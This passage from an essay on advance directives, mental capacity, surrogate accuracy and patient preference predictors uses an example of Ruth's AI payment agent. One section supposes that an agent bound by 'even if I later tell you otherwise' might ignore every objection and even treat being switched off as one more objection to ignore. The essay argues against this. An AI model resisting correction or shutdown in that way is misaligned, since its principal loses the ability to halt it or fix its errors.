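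The psychiatrist who helps write the directive may later enforce it, and the patient knows this when she signs. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment, although it supports advance planning. Gergel and colleagues answer that many patients want to be able to request such treatment for themselves. That is a good reason to offer directives to those who want them, but not to press one on the respondent who wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". An independent court or examiner helps balance the power between patient and psychiatrist. An expiry date also helps, because the two must then discuss the directive again while she is well.

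### Gambling sites and night-time purchases

In his lecture, Schelling asked whether he could have his bank refuse a check from his "impostor" self if that self failed a diagnostic test. He thought this would seldom be possible. An AI agent that handles payments can do something similar. Ruth could tell hers to refuse all deposits to gambling sites, or to buy nothing between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

Such a rule is much less drastic than a psychiatric directive. Nobody locks Ruth up, and if she can still use her bank's website, she can place the bet herself. The agent is then like a friend who has promised not to hand over cigarettes. Schelling thought the dangers of giving up one's freedom were smallest when the government didn't have to enforce the arrangement. The triggers are simpler too. The agent can read the time from a clock and usually recognize a gambling site from the payee's name, so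 it doesn't have to assess Ruth's state of mind.

It is harder to decide what the agent should do when Ruth objects. It could refuse outright, make her wait, or ask somebody else. Suppose that at 2 a.m. she wants to bet $500 on a match that starts in an hour. On another night, also at 2 a.m., she needs a 6 a.m. flight because her sister is dying.

| What the agent does | The bet | The flight | How Ruth can get past the rule |
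|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses flatly | It doesn't place it | It doesn't book it | She can't until the rule expires |
| Waits 24 hours | The match is over before the money moves | The plane leaves without her | She asks and still wants it a day later |
| Asks a friend she has named | The friend probably says no | The friend says yes, if awake | She persuades the friend |

A flat refusal to release people from their earlier commitments is the easiest policy to carry out, but it handles surprises worst because no one can write all the exceptions in advance. In Schelling's examples, a man who has bound himself never to smoke might learn that he is terminally ill or that tobacco doesn't harm him in particular, and people who gave up their driving licenses might suddenly need to drive.

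A delay leaves the decision with Ruth. It protects her from a harmful impulse that would pass before the wait ends, which is why legislatures use waiting periods for some decisions. In *Early Decisions*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues examine delays and self-chosen purchase limits for cigarettes, which help people keep to their long-run goals without binding them completely. They argue that where people's preferences differ, letting each person ration herself works better than a uniform tax, although the rules have social costs. But a delay works badly against a steady craving, because a determined gambler could request a deposit every evening so that one was always about to come through.

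Unlike a clock or a list of banned sites, the friend can listen to reasons, and would understand about the sister at once. This is the nobleman's method, with the friend in his wife's place. But it gives another person power over Ruth's money and knowledge of her habits. Her son would be a poor choice if he hopes to borrow from her. The friend might also be asleep at 2 a.m., or get tired of these calls.

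A delay is usually the best default because it doesn't put anyone else in charge of a capable adult. Ruth can add a friend for emergencies. A flat refusal makes sense for acts she would rarely have a good reason to do in a hurry, such as betting.

### Can a command forbid its own repeal?

If Ruth's agent applied "even if I later tell you otherwise" to the message in which she cancels her rule, it would act like the agent that ranks every older command above every newer one, at least for large transfers. Parfit's example of the general shows why this is a mistake when the principal is of sound mind. The troops should obey his later order to retreat, despite what his first order said about later ones.

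An AI agent has a further reason to keep listening to objections, because it may have misunderstood the rule. Suppose it has classified Ruth's pharmacy as a gambling site and refuses to pay for her blood pressure pills. She is probably the only person who will notice the mistake. If the agent ignores every objection to the gambling rule, it will ignore this one too. Her only remaining option may be to switch the agent off, and an agent that applied the clause strictly enough might treat that as another objection to ignore.

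So a corrigible agent can accept an instruction to refuse a particular kind of purchase for a while, but not an instruction to stop being corrigible. Ruth must still be able to halt it, tell it what her rule means, and cancel the rule within a reasonable time. If a cancellation takes effect after a week, the agent behaves like the delayed agent among the five ways of ranking commands, which remains correctable as long as the delay is modest. Psychiatric directives work similarly, since patients give up the power to revoke them during an episode but keep it the rest of the time.

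Ruth can cancel the rule, so it doesn't bind her completely, but it only has to last longer than the impulse. A person who cancels on Sunday, waits a week and then places a bet has had seven days to reconsider, unlike someone betting on impulse at 2 a.m. Some gamblers would want a month's wait, and a few would want a permanent lock. They would do better to ask the bank or the gambling company for it. If the bank blocks the payment, the agent can still obey Ruth fully, tell her why the payment failed, and help her apply to have the block lifted.

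A one-day wait would also suit Ruth's $5,000 limit, but she never mentioned one, and the agent can't be sure she would have chosen it. When she makes the rule and says "even if I later tell you otherwise", the agent should ask how she wants to be able to cancel it.

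## What counts as an objection when a person's capacity is in doubt?

Even if Ruth and her agent agree on how she can cancel her rule, the agent still has to recognize when she has done so. Doctors who care for patients with dementia have a harder version of this task. When a patient says no, cries, or pulls her arm away, she may be withdrawing an earlier instruction, expressing a wish they should consider, or just reacting to a cold hand.

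### How doctors assess capacity

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate her choice. She has to retain the information only long enough to decide. Others must presume that she has capacity until someone shows that she lacks it, and an unwise choice isn't enough proof.

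American doctors use similar criteria. In *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy*, Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat (2021) also expect the patient to appreciate her own condition, state her choice clearly and consistently, and give her reasons.

Suppose a woman with mild dementia has pneumonia. Her doctor explains the illness and the antibiotics, then asks her to describe them in her own words. She says she has a bad chest and might die without the pills, but she has had enough of treatment. She has capacity for this decision, even if she forgets the conversation within the hour. If she instead thinks the pills are for her cat, she lacks capacity for this decision, though she can still choose her own lunch. In that case, her doctor should try again at a time of day when she is usually clearer.

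Weighing information is the hardest ability to judge. A patient may repeat every fact correctly but be unable to use any of them because she is convinced she can't die. But a doctor who dislikes a patient's choice may mistake unusual priorities for an inability to weigh.

Pressure from other people is a separate problem. The RTE, the regional committees that review every reported euthanasia case in the Netherlands, distinguishes *internal voluntariness* (the patient can determine her own wishes) from *external voluntariness* (nobody is pressuring her). A patient could pass every test of capacity and still be repeating what her son told her to say.

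### Withdrawal, preference and resistance

A *considered withdrawal* comes from someone who has capacity and understands that she is taking back her earlier instruction. It ends the instruction, whatever her reasons.

A patient without capacity may still have a *settled preference*. For example, she may be unable to weigh her old directive but say most days that she likes the garden and wants to stay. She can't revoke the directive, but her words are good evidence of how her life is going. Some of Dworkin's critics would give her words authority of their own.

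*Bare resistance*, such as pulling away from a needle, is much harder to interpret. The patient may be objecting to the treatment, the pain or the nurse. Her caregivers can learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as by numbing the skin or sending a different nurse. If she still pulls away, and again the next day, her resistance begins to look like a preference.

### The Dutch case of 2016

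Under a 2002 Dutch law, a doctor who ends a patient's life at her request commits no offense if the doctor meets certain conditions and reports the death. The request must be voluntary and well considered, and the patient's suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. If she can no longer express her will, an earlier written request can replace a spoken one.

*On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) describes a 74-year-old woman it calls Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. When doctors diagnosed Mrs. Cornel with Alzheimer's disease in 2012, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still fairly clear-headed. In January 2015 she changed the condition to when she thought the time was right. She also signed a standard clause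 accepting that a doctor might act on the request even though she might have changed her mind if fully conscious.

Mrs. Cornel's later statements were ambiguous. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) reports that she often said at home that she wanted to die, "but not now", and that she never asked her family doctor to perform euthanasia. She entered a nursing home in March 2016, where she wandered the corridors at night, banging on doors in search of her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when the home's geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked whether she should help her die, Mrs. Cornel looked bewildered and said that this would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes.

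Arends observed her for a month and consulted her family, the staff and two independent doctors, one of them a psychiatrist. They all agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive were met. On the day, Arends secretly put a sedative in her coffee. Mrs. Cornel was still half awake 45 minutes later, so Arends injected a second dose and then began injecting a drug to induce a coma. Mrs. Cornel started to sit up. The review committee wrote that her family helped hold her down while Arends quickly finished the injection. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back. Arends first reported physical resistance but later said that the movement could equally have been a shock reaction, and an anesthetist judged it a reflex.

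We can infer very little about what a heavily sedated woman wants from the fact that she sits up. But we can't infer much from her failure to protest earlier either, since nobody had told her what was about to happen.

### The prosecution and the Supreme Court's ruling

The review committee found that Arends had not met the legal conditions. It thought the two versions of the directive conflicted, that she should therefore have been more cautious, and that she should have stopped when Mrs. Cornel sat up. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, partly because she had not even tried to discuss the plan with her patient. A higher board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Arends had said that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs. Cornel had told her not to, because dementia meant such statements were no longer significant.

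Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder, though they asked the court not to punish her. It was the first prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 law. In 2019 a court in The Hague cleared her. It reasoned that if Mrs. Cornel had wanted euthanasia only at a moment she chose herself, her directive would have been only notice of a future request. The court also found no legal duty to ask a patient without capacity to confirm her directive, because such a duty would defeat the directive's purpose.

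On April 21, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the decision and quashed the warning. It ruled that a doctor may interpret a written request in light of everything that shows what the patient intended. The request must specifically cover advanced dementia, and the patient must be suffering unbearably. Her words or behavior can still prevent euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one she described in the request. Because patients with advanced dementia can behave unpredictably, the doctor may have reason to give a sedative beforehand.

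Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) conclude in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that patients who seem content can't qualify for euthanasia. So if Margo, the happy painter, had requested euthanasia in her directive, a Dutch doctor could not lawfully carry it out.

The review committees changed their guidance that November. Under RTE's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an objection made while the patient can still express her will may count as a withdrawal, and a withdrawal rules out euthanasia. A later objection can't withdraw the directive, but the doctor must consider it as evidence of her present condition. The doctor doesn't have to ask whether she currently wants to live or die. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported in December that the Dutch medical association had dropped its advice against euthanasia for patients with whom communication is impossible. None of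 the main changes listed in RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026) is to the section on written directives.

Such cases remain rare. RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025* counts 10,341 reports of euthanasia that year, 499 of them for dementia. The patient still had capacity in 492 of those. That year, the committees judged 11 cases in which a written request from a patient with advanced dementia replaced a spoken one.

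### For and against the ruling

Wijsbek and Nys defend Arends. They think it made no sense to ask Mrs. Cornel to confirm her request, because she no longer recognized herself in the mirror and couldn't apply the idea of euthanasia to herself. She had seen her mother's decline, so she knew what she wanted to avoid. Like John Davis, they argue that her old values still counted because she had never replaced them with new ones. Since Mrs. Cornel was suffering, respect for her directive and concern for her welfare supported the same decision. But they admit that killing a conscious person who doesn't know it is about to happen "smacks of murder".

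Buijsen objects to how the Supreme Court reached its decision. The law applies to patients who can no longer express their will. Read literally, that would cover only someone in a deep coma. The court chose a broader reading, relying entirely on parliamentary papers from about twenty years earlier. It never mentioned the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which require states that allow euthanasia to protect people who can't freely choose it. Buijsen accepts that the court's interpretation may be the best one, but he doesn't think the court showed that it was.

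He is also puzzled that Mrs. Cornel added words about choosing the time herself. Wijsbek and Nys suggest she did so because her geriatrician at the time had told her that the medical association still required patients to confirm their wish. This makes it less likely that she was having doubts. But it also suggests that she expected somebody to ask her first, which makes the secret sedation harder to defend than the decision to follow her directive.

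A clearer form might have helped. Kollisch and colleagues describe the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, which lets a patient choose whether her caregivers should follow it despite what she says later, or her surrogate should consider her past wishes but decide according to her present circumstances.

### Taking back a refusal of treatment

Mrs. Cornel asked for something to be done to her, whereas most advance directives refuse treatment. Legal systems differ on what it takes to revoke such a refusal.

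Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person can withdraw an advance refusal while she has capacity, and needn't do so in writing. The refusal also fails if she has done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. The Act requires capacity for a withdrawal but doesn't expressly require it for inconsistent conduct, so what she does after losing capacity might count too.

In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), decided before the Act, a young Jehovah's Witness had signed a document refusing blood and stating that she could revoke it only in writing. Two years later she was critically ill and couldn't speak for herself. Her father told the court that she had become engaged to a Muslim man, had promised to return to Islam and had stopped attending the Witnesses' meetings. The judge allowed the transfusion. He also held that nobody can make an advance refusal irrevocable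 or limit how it may be revoked, so a clause like Ruth's "even if I later tell you otherwise" would have had no effect.

In 2021, a judge applied the Act's wording to the case of an elderly Jehovah's Witness with dementia who had refused blood in a document twenty years earlier. She had since given her children power of attorney over her health without mentioning the refusal. The judge counted this among the conduct that was clearly inconsistent with the refusal.

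Some American states make revocation much easier. In Texas, a patient can revoke her directive at any time, whatever her mental state, by destroying it or saying she revokes it. Florida requires the patient to be competent. When a directive refuses lifesaving treatment, the Texas rule protects patients from the worse mistake, because doctors can stop a treatment they shouldn't have started but can't revive a patient they wrongly let die. But the rule also allows one confused remark to cancel a decision the patient considered for years and can no longer make again.

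### Why refusals usually bind and requests usually don't

A patient who refuses treatment in advance is asking other people to leave her alone. She was entitled to that when she wrote the refusal, and Kollisch and colleagues note that the US Constitution protects the right to refuse even lifesaving treatment. If she requests treatment instead, she is asking somebody else to act. Even a patient with capacity can't force a doctor to perform an operation that he thinks is wrong, and writing the demand down in advance doesn't give her that power.

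Wijsbek and Nys make the same distinction about euthanasia. They argue that treating a patient against her will violates her autonomy, but declining to end her life does not, because patients have no right that obliges a doctor to kill them. The Dutch committees likewise state that doctors may refuse even when a case meets every legal condition, and many do. Kollisch and colleagues report that 60% of surveyed Dutch citizens thought euthanasia by advance directive should be available to people with dementia, but fewer than a quarter of physicians were willing to perform it.

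Hand feeding is a difficult case for this distinction. A "do not feed me" directive is a refusal, but following it may mean ignoring a hungry woman asking for soup. Kollisch and colleagues found no American law that requires caregivers to withhold food by mouth, and nursing home lawyers routinely advise staff not to follow such directives.

Ruth's $5,000 limit works like a refusal, since it requires the agent to leave her money where it is. Suppose she had also told the agent to sell her house once she moved into care, "whatever I say then". That instruction would be closer to Mrs. Cornel's request. If Ruth protested from the care home, the agent would need much stronger evidence to go ahead with the sale than to withhold a payment.

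### How an AI agent can misread an objection

Arends had a month with her patient and could ask people who knew the patient. Ruth's agent may have only one message, and the obvious clues in it are unreliable. Ruth might make spelling mistakes at 3 a.m. because she is having a stroke, or because she is typing in the dark. A calm, well-written message could come from a thief who has her phone.

Checking Ruth's identity solves only part of the problem. A passcode may expose a thief, but Ruth will enter it correctly when she is frightened and on the phone with the stranger. Asking her what the payment is for tests her understanding, but the stranger can tell her what to answer. She may also have legal capacity but believe a lie.

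An agent that remembers years of conversations with someone may use them to guess at her present capacity, which it can't see. BioEdge describes a study of 75 Dutch euthanasia reports involving dementia. In some of them, doctors had relied on a patient's past conversations to confirm that she was competent now. Ruth's agent could make the same mistake by approving a payment because it seems in character, or the opposite mistake by treating an unusual purchase as a symptom.

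| What is really happening | What the agent concludes | What the mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants a car | She is impaired | She can't use her own money, and the dealer sells the car to someone else |
| A stranger is deceiving her | She has changed her mind | She may lose her savings for good |
| A thief has her phone | She has changed her mind | The same, and she finds out only afterwards |
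| A fever has left her confused, and she orders $6,000 worth of mattresses | She has changed her mind | She spends a week returning them |

An agent usually does more harm by mistaking fraud for a change of mind than by mistaking a change of mind for fraud, but the second error may be much more common. Suppose that 1,000 people ask their agents for an exception to a spending rule, and that 20 of the requests come from somebody who is impaired, deceived or impersonating the owner. If the agents catch 90% of these and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will hold 18 payments correctly and 49 by mistake. Nearly three-quarters of the people they suspect will be clear-headed and acting freely.

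Whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. If each bad payment would lose $10,000 and each mistaken hold causes $50 worth of trouble, the agents prevent $180,000 in losses and cause $2,450 worth of trouble. If the payments are for $30 each, the agents prevent only $540 in losses and still cause $2,450 worth of trouble. Some mistaken holds also do far more than $50 worth of harm, such as one that makes Ruth miss the flight to her dying sister.

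These figures assume that a person whose capacity is in doubt can resolve that doubt. If the agent instead reasons as Arends did, and gives no weight to anything Ruth says once it has decided that she is impaired, her protests can't correct it if it is wrong. Doctors assess capacity for one decision at one time, and the agent should do the same. If it holds a payment on Tuesday because Ruth seems confused, it should assess her again when she writes on Wednesday.

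## How should an agent decide when the earlier instruction does not settle the matter?

Ruth's rule covers only large transfers to new payees, so her agent has no instruction to follow when her home insurer raises the premium from $90 to $140 a month and wants an answer by Friday. Surrogates are often in this position, because most patients leave no directive and no directive can cover every illness. Surrogates then use substituted judgment, which works only if they can tell what the patient would have chosen, and researchers have measured how often they can.

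### How often do surrogates guess right?

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described situations in which the patient could no longer decide. In one, she has been in a coma on a ventilator for months after a stroke, and her heart stops. The patient said whether she would want doctors to revive her, and the surrogate separately predicted her answer. Surrogates were right in 68% of 19,526 pairs of answers. Those chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and having discussed treatment with the patient didn't improve accuracy.

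The finding about discussion is less secure than the others. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies in which the imagined patient has dementia or another cognitive impairment. Agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and a few of the studies found that surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient discuss her wishes or values. But *I Wish I Knew*, which looks at older couples, cites evidence that these conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know", so a relative who has had one may be more confident without being more accurate.

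A coin toss would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so 68% may sound respectable. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, set surrogates a harder comparison. They used polls to write one rule for everybody. It predicts that a patient wants lifesaving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise that she doesn't. In the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68% because these scenarios were easier.)

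So surrogates who had known the patient for years did no better overall than a rule that used no information about her. They may still have known things the rule missed, since the surrogates and the rule could have been wrong about different patients. But surrogates at a real bedside are grieving and short of sleep, and could well do worse than they did in a study.

### How stable are people's wishes?

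Even a correct guess about what a patient wanted last year may be wrong today. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found that more than 70% of preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same over time in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), gives a different impression. It covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, and in 10 of those studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

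Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviews count. Murali and colleagues treat a patient as having changed if she ever gave a different answer during the study, and the more often researchers asked, the more changes they found. Among the better studies, each additional interview was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed. Suppose each time a researcher returns, a patient has a 10% chance of giving a different answer than last time. After two interviews, 10% of patients will have changed. After seven, 47% will have changed, even though any two consecutive answers match 90% of the time.

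Some changes in preference are also temporary. Murali and colleagues link them to distress, hopelessness, a recent hospital stay and misunderstandings about the prognosis. They conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded long before. That is good advice while the patient can still take part. Once she can't, her old answer still came from her, and the figures give no reason to think a relative's guess would be closer to what she wants now.

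These reviews make it easier to believe Ruth's son when he writes that she no longer wants her rule, but they also give the agent reason to doubt that he would know. Suppose that 1,000 people have made such a rule, that 200 of them have stopped wanting it, and that their sons judge correctly 68% of the time, whether or not the parent has changed their mind. Then 136 sons will correctly report a change of mind and 256 will report one that never happened. A son's report of a change therefore raises the chance that his mother has changed her mind from 20% to about 35%. The 68% comes from a different task, so the exact result means little, but when most people haven't changed their minds, even a fairly perceptive son who reports a change can be more likely wrong than right.

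He would help more by telling the agent what he has seen. "She would no longer want it" is a conclusion. "At dinner on Sunday she told me the limit was a nuisance and she was going to remove it" is evidence with a date, and the agent can ask Ruth about it. If she lacked capacity, a surrogate's report of a particular remark would deserve more weight than his general impression for the same reason. (She could also have given him leeway to depart from her wishes, and then he wouldn't need to guess right.)

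### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

If one crude rule can predict a patient's wishes as well as the family can, a better rule might predict them more accurately. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health and values, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a given patient is to want a particular treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had earlier imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who gets pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, his doctor has strong evidence that he would too.

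Critics objected that this evidence concerns other people. In reply, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model, or training it further, on one person's emails, health records, posts and answers to questions about treatment. In the paper's example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor based on the population might indicate that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, while one trained on her own writing might indicate that she would accept it. The personalized predictor would also estimate how sure she was and how much say she would have wanted her family to have.

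Earp and colleagues had not finished a prototype by April 2026, but other researchers have tested simpler versions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, another used data a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added information about the person's own preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticized the personalized predictor.

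Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, on artificial patients whose answers they generated from real patients' answers. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 artificial patients with a history of cancer, who chose between treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a 2026 conference study, used 605 artificial patients who chose between donor kidneys.

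| Test | What the model had to go on | Correct predictions | A simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation, real people | Survey answers | Up to 70.6% | About 65%, by always predicting "yes" |
| Cancer treatment, artificial patients | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% | 50%, by tossing a coin |
| Donor kidneys, artificial patients | 1 earlier choice | 75.5% | 50%, by tossing a coin |
| Donor kidneys, artificial patients | 5 earlier choices | 80.0% | 50%, by tossing a coin |

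The Swiss result is the most relevant to real patients, but it is less impressive than it looks. The 65% comes from *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which used a different sample from the same survey and found that 65.2% of people wanted resuscitation. Someone who knew only that figure could have come within about six points of the best model by predicting that everyone wanted it. The same study found that only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and that people who overestimated it were more likely to want the procedure. A model that perfectly predicts their answers will therefore also reproduce any preferences based on that mistake.

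The tests with artificial patients show that a language model can learn something from a few choices. But a statistical model produced those choices, so they may be more consistent than a frightened person's. The kidney result may also depend heavily on preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that lasts longer. Newer models may do better than GPT-4 on both tasks.

### Why a correct prediction is not a decision

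Earp and colleagues discuss critics of preference predictors, including John and Sharadin, who argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than accurately predicting her choice. Similarly, if you take your neighbor's ladder without asking because you are certain he would lend it to you, you may be right about him, but he hasn't lent it to you. On a strong version of this view, whoever decides for the patient should use only the reasons and evidence that she would have used herself. She might refuse a ventilator because of her faith or because she watched her father die on one, but not because 80% of women her age refuse it, so the person deciding for her should not rely on that figure.

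Using a personalized predictor partly addresses this objection because its forecasts are based on what she wrote and chose. But a forecast is still not her decision, and even Dworkin's precedent autonomy covers only decisions she actually made.

The better reply is that an unconscious patient can't make a decision, so her doctors must choose between ways of guessing what she would want. If one way is right more often, it is hard to see how using a less accurate one respects her more. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that nobody can confirm a particular prediction about such a patient. She can't answer now, and she may die without answering. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she would say. Every way of guessing has this problem, including asking her husband, but researchers can still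 compare methods by testing them on people who can answer.

This reply works for the unconscious patient because there is nobody to ask, but it doesn't justify taking the ladder when your neighbor is at home and you could ask.

Accuracy could also give a predictor more power than its designers intend. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a personalized predictor worked very well, surrogates and doctors might feel obliged to follow it, even when they believed something else would be better for the patient. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should control how doctors use it. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based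 their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what she would have chosen.

### Written instructions and past choices

An AI agent can learn what its principal wants from what she tells it or from what she has done before. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant made 13 choices between lotteries, such as a certain sum or an 80% chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves so the researchers could compare these with the agent's choices.

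An agent that knew nothing about the participant matched 65% of the new choices. An agent given the written instructions matched 71%, and one given the 13 earlier choices matched 74%. Two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided they weren't choices on which nearly everyone agrees. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

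The agent with written instructions did worse mainly because people found the instructions hard to write. When Claude wrote a description of each participant's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description matched 73%. People whose choices followed no simple formula had the most trouble. For example, someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Standard economic theory rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four. The more of these reversals a participant showed, the worse both agents did, and the drop was larger for the agent with written instructions.

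The averages hide large differences between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and written instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Participants couldn't tell which worked better for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that served them better, which is not reliably better than chance.

For Ruth's insurance, this is a good reason to look at what she has done before. If she has renewed the policy through eleven earlier increases, her agent can learn more from that than from a remark that she likes to keep costs down. Her $5,000 rule is different, because Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct when it matches what the participant goes on to choose. That is a sensible test for lotteries, but if Ruth had a rule against gambling, an agent that learned from her past bets could predict the next one perfectly, and placing it would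 be exactly what she told the agent not to do. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when temptation leads people to act against what they say, it may be unclear whether their words or their actions show their true preference.

They also gave agents both written instructions and a record of past choices, and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different options. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Even 67% is too low for an agent with standing instructions, because past choices should fill gaps in an instruction, not override it.

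### Best interests in English law

The best-interests standard bases the decision on what would be good for the patient, which seems to avoid this guessing. In England and Wales, it governs nearly every decision for a person who lacks capacity, unless she made a valid advance refusal that applies. But section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act still requires the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. He must also involve her as far as he reasonably can, consult the people who care for her where practicable, and consider whether she is likely to regain capacity and, if so, when.

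The Act doesn't rank these factors, so courts have had to work out how much her wishes count. In *Aintree v James* (2013), a hospital wanted a ruling that it could withhold resuscitation and other invasive treatment from David James, who had spent months in intensive care, if he got worse. His family objected. The Court of Appeal ruled for the hospital and held that courts should judge a patient's wishes by what a reasonable patient would think. The UK Supreme Court rejected that standard. Lady Hale wrote that the purpose of the test is to "consider matters from the patient's point of view", which includes asking what he would probably think of the treatment. She added that his wishes need not prevail, since even a patient with capacity can't have every treatment he wants. The Supreme Court still upheld the result, because James's condition had become much worse by the time the Court of Appeal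 ruled.

Present wishes can also be decisive. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused to let surgeons amputate his badly infected foot, though he would probably die without the operation. He lacked the mental capacity to make the decision, but the judge wrote that losing capacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights. After visiting the man in the hospital and finding him firmly against the operation, the judge declined to authorize it.

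Critics have long called the best-interests standard paternalistic because it lets other people override what someone wants for what they take to be her own good. These two cases answer the crude version of that charge, in which a doctor asks only what a sensible person would choose. But the Act doesn't specify how much weight a patient's wishes must get, so a decision-maker can still hear and record them, then do what he had planned all along. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants the standard abandoned for adults. In a 2014 comment on the disability convention, it called for decisions based on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences whenever nobody can determine what she wants.

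The Committee's proposal would make it harder to ignore the patient. But it would also make more decisions depend on the kind of guess that surrogates get wrong about a third of the time, and it gives little help when a patient's past and present wishes conflict. A presumption in favor of her wishes, which a decision-maker could overcome only by pointing to a serious harm, would address most of the paternalism and still protect a patient whose wishes nobody can discover.

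### A case in which the two standards disagree

Suppose that in ten years Ruth has advanced dementia and shares a room in a care home. After paying the home's fees, she has $600 a month left. For thirty years she has given that amount each month to a charity for refugees. One winter she turned off her heating to keep up the payments. She left no instructions about the gift, and she no longer remembers the charity. Her roommate shouts at night, and Ruth cries and hardly sleeps. A single room would cost another $600 a month.

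A surrogate who applies substituted judgment would probably continue the gift, because Ruth has already shown that she would put up with discomfort to make it. A surrogate who applies a generic best-interests standard would instead consider her sleep and distress, and pay for the single room.

English law would have him consider both the thirty years of giving and the crying. I think he should pay for the room. Ruth accepted a cold house for a winter when she understood why she was cold and could turn the heating back on. Now she suffers every night, doesn't know why and can't end it. Her past giving still obliges him to find out whether the home could move the roommate instead, which would cost nothing, and to resume the payments if money becomes available. Under the generic standard, he would have no reason to think about the refugees.

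### Asking the principal

The researchers who tested surrogates could check their answers against the patients' own because the patients could still speak. Medicine needs these standards because a surrogate for an unconscious patient cannot check. Ruth's agent can usually message her to ask what she wants.

The Mental Capacity Act requires a decision-maker to consider whether the patient will regain capacity, partly because some decisions can wait until she does. An AI agent's principal may be unavailable only because she is asleep or on a plane. If Ruth doesn't answer by Friday, her agent should choose the option she can most easily undo. It could pay for one month of insurance, so that the house stays covered, and ask her again before committing her to a year.

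An agent that asked Ruth about everything would be little use to her. A rough test is to multiply the chance that the agent is wrong by the loss a mistake would cause, then check whether the result is large enough to justify interrupting her. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that Ruth would renew for a year, and that renewing against her wishes would waste $600. The expected loss is $60, which justifies taking a minute of her time. If it is also 90% sure that she wants seedless oranges, and the wrong kind would waste 50 cents, the expected loss is 5 cents and it should buy the oranges without asking. The test assumes that the agent knows how often it is wrong, so when a mistake would be large or permanent, it should ask even if it feels sure.

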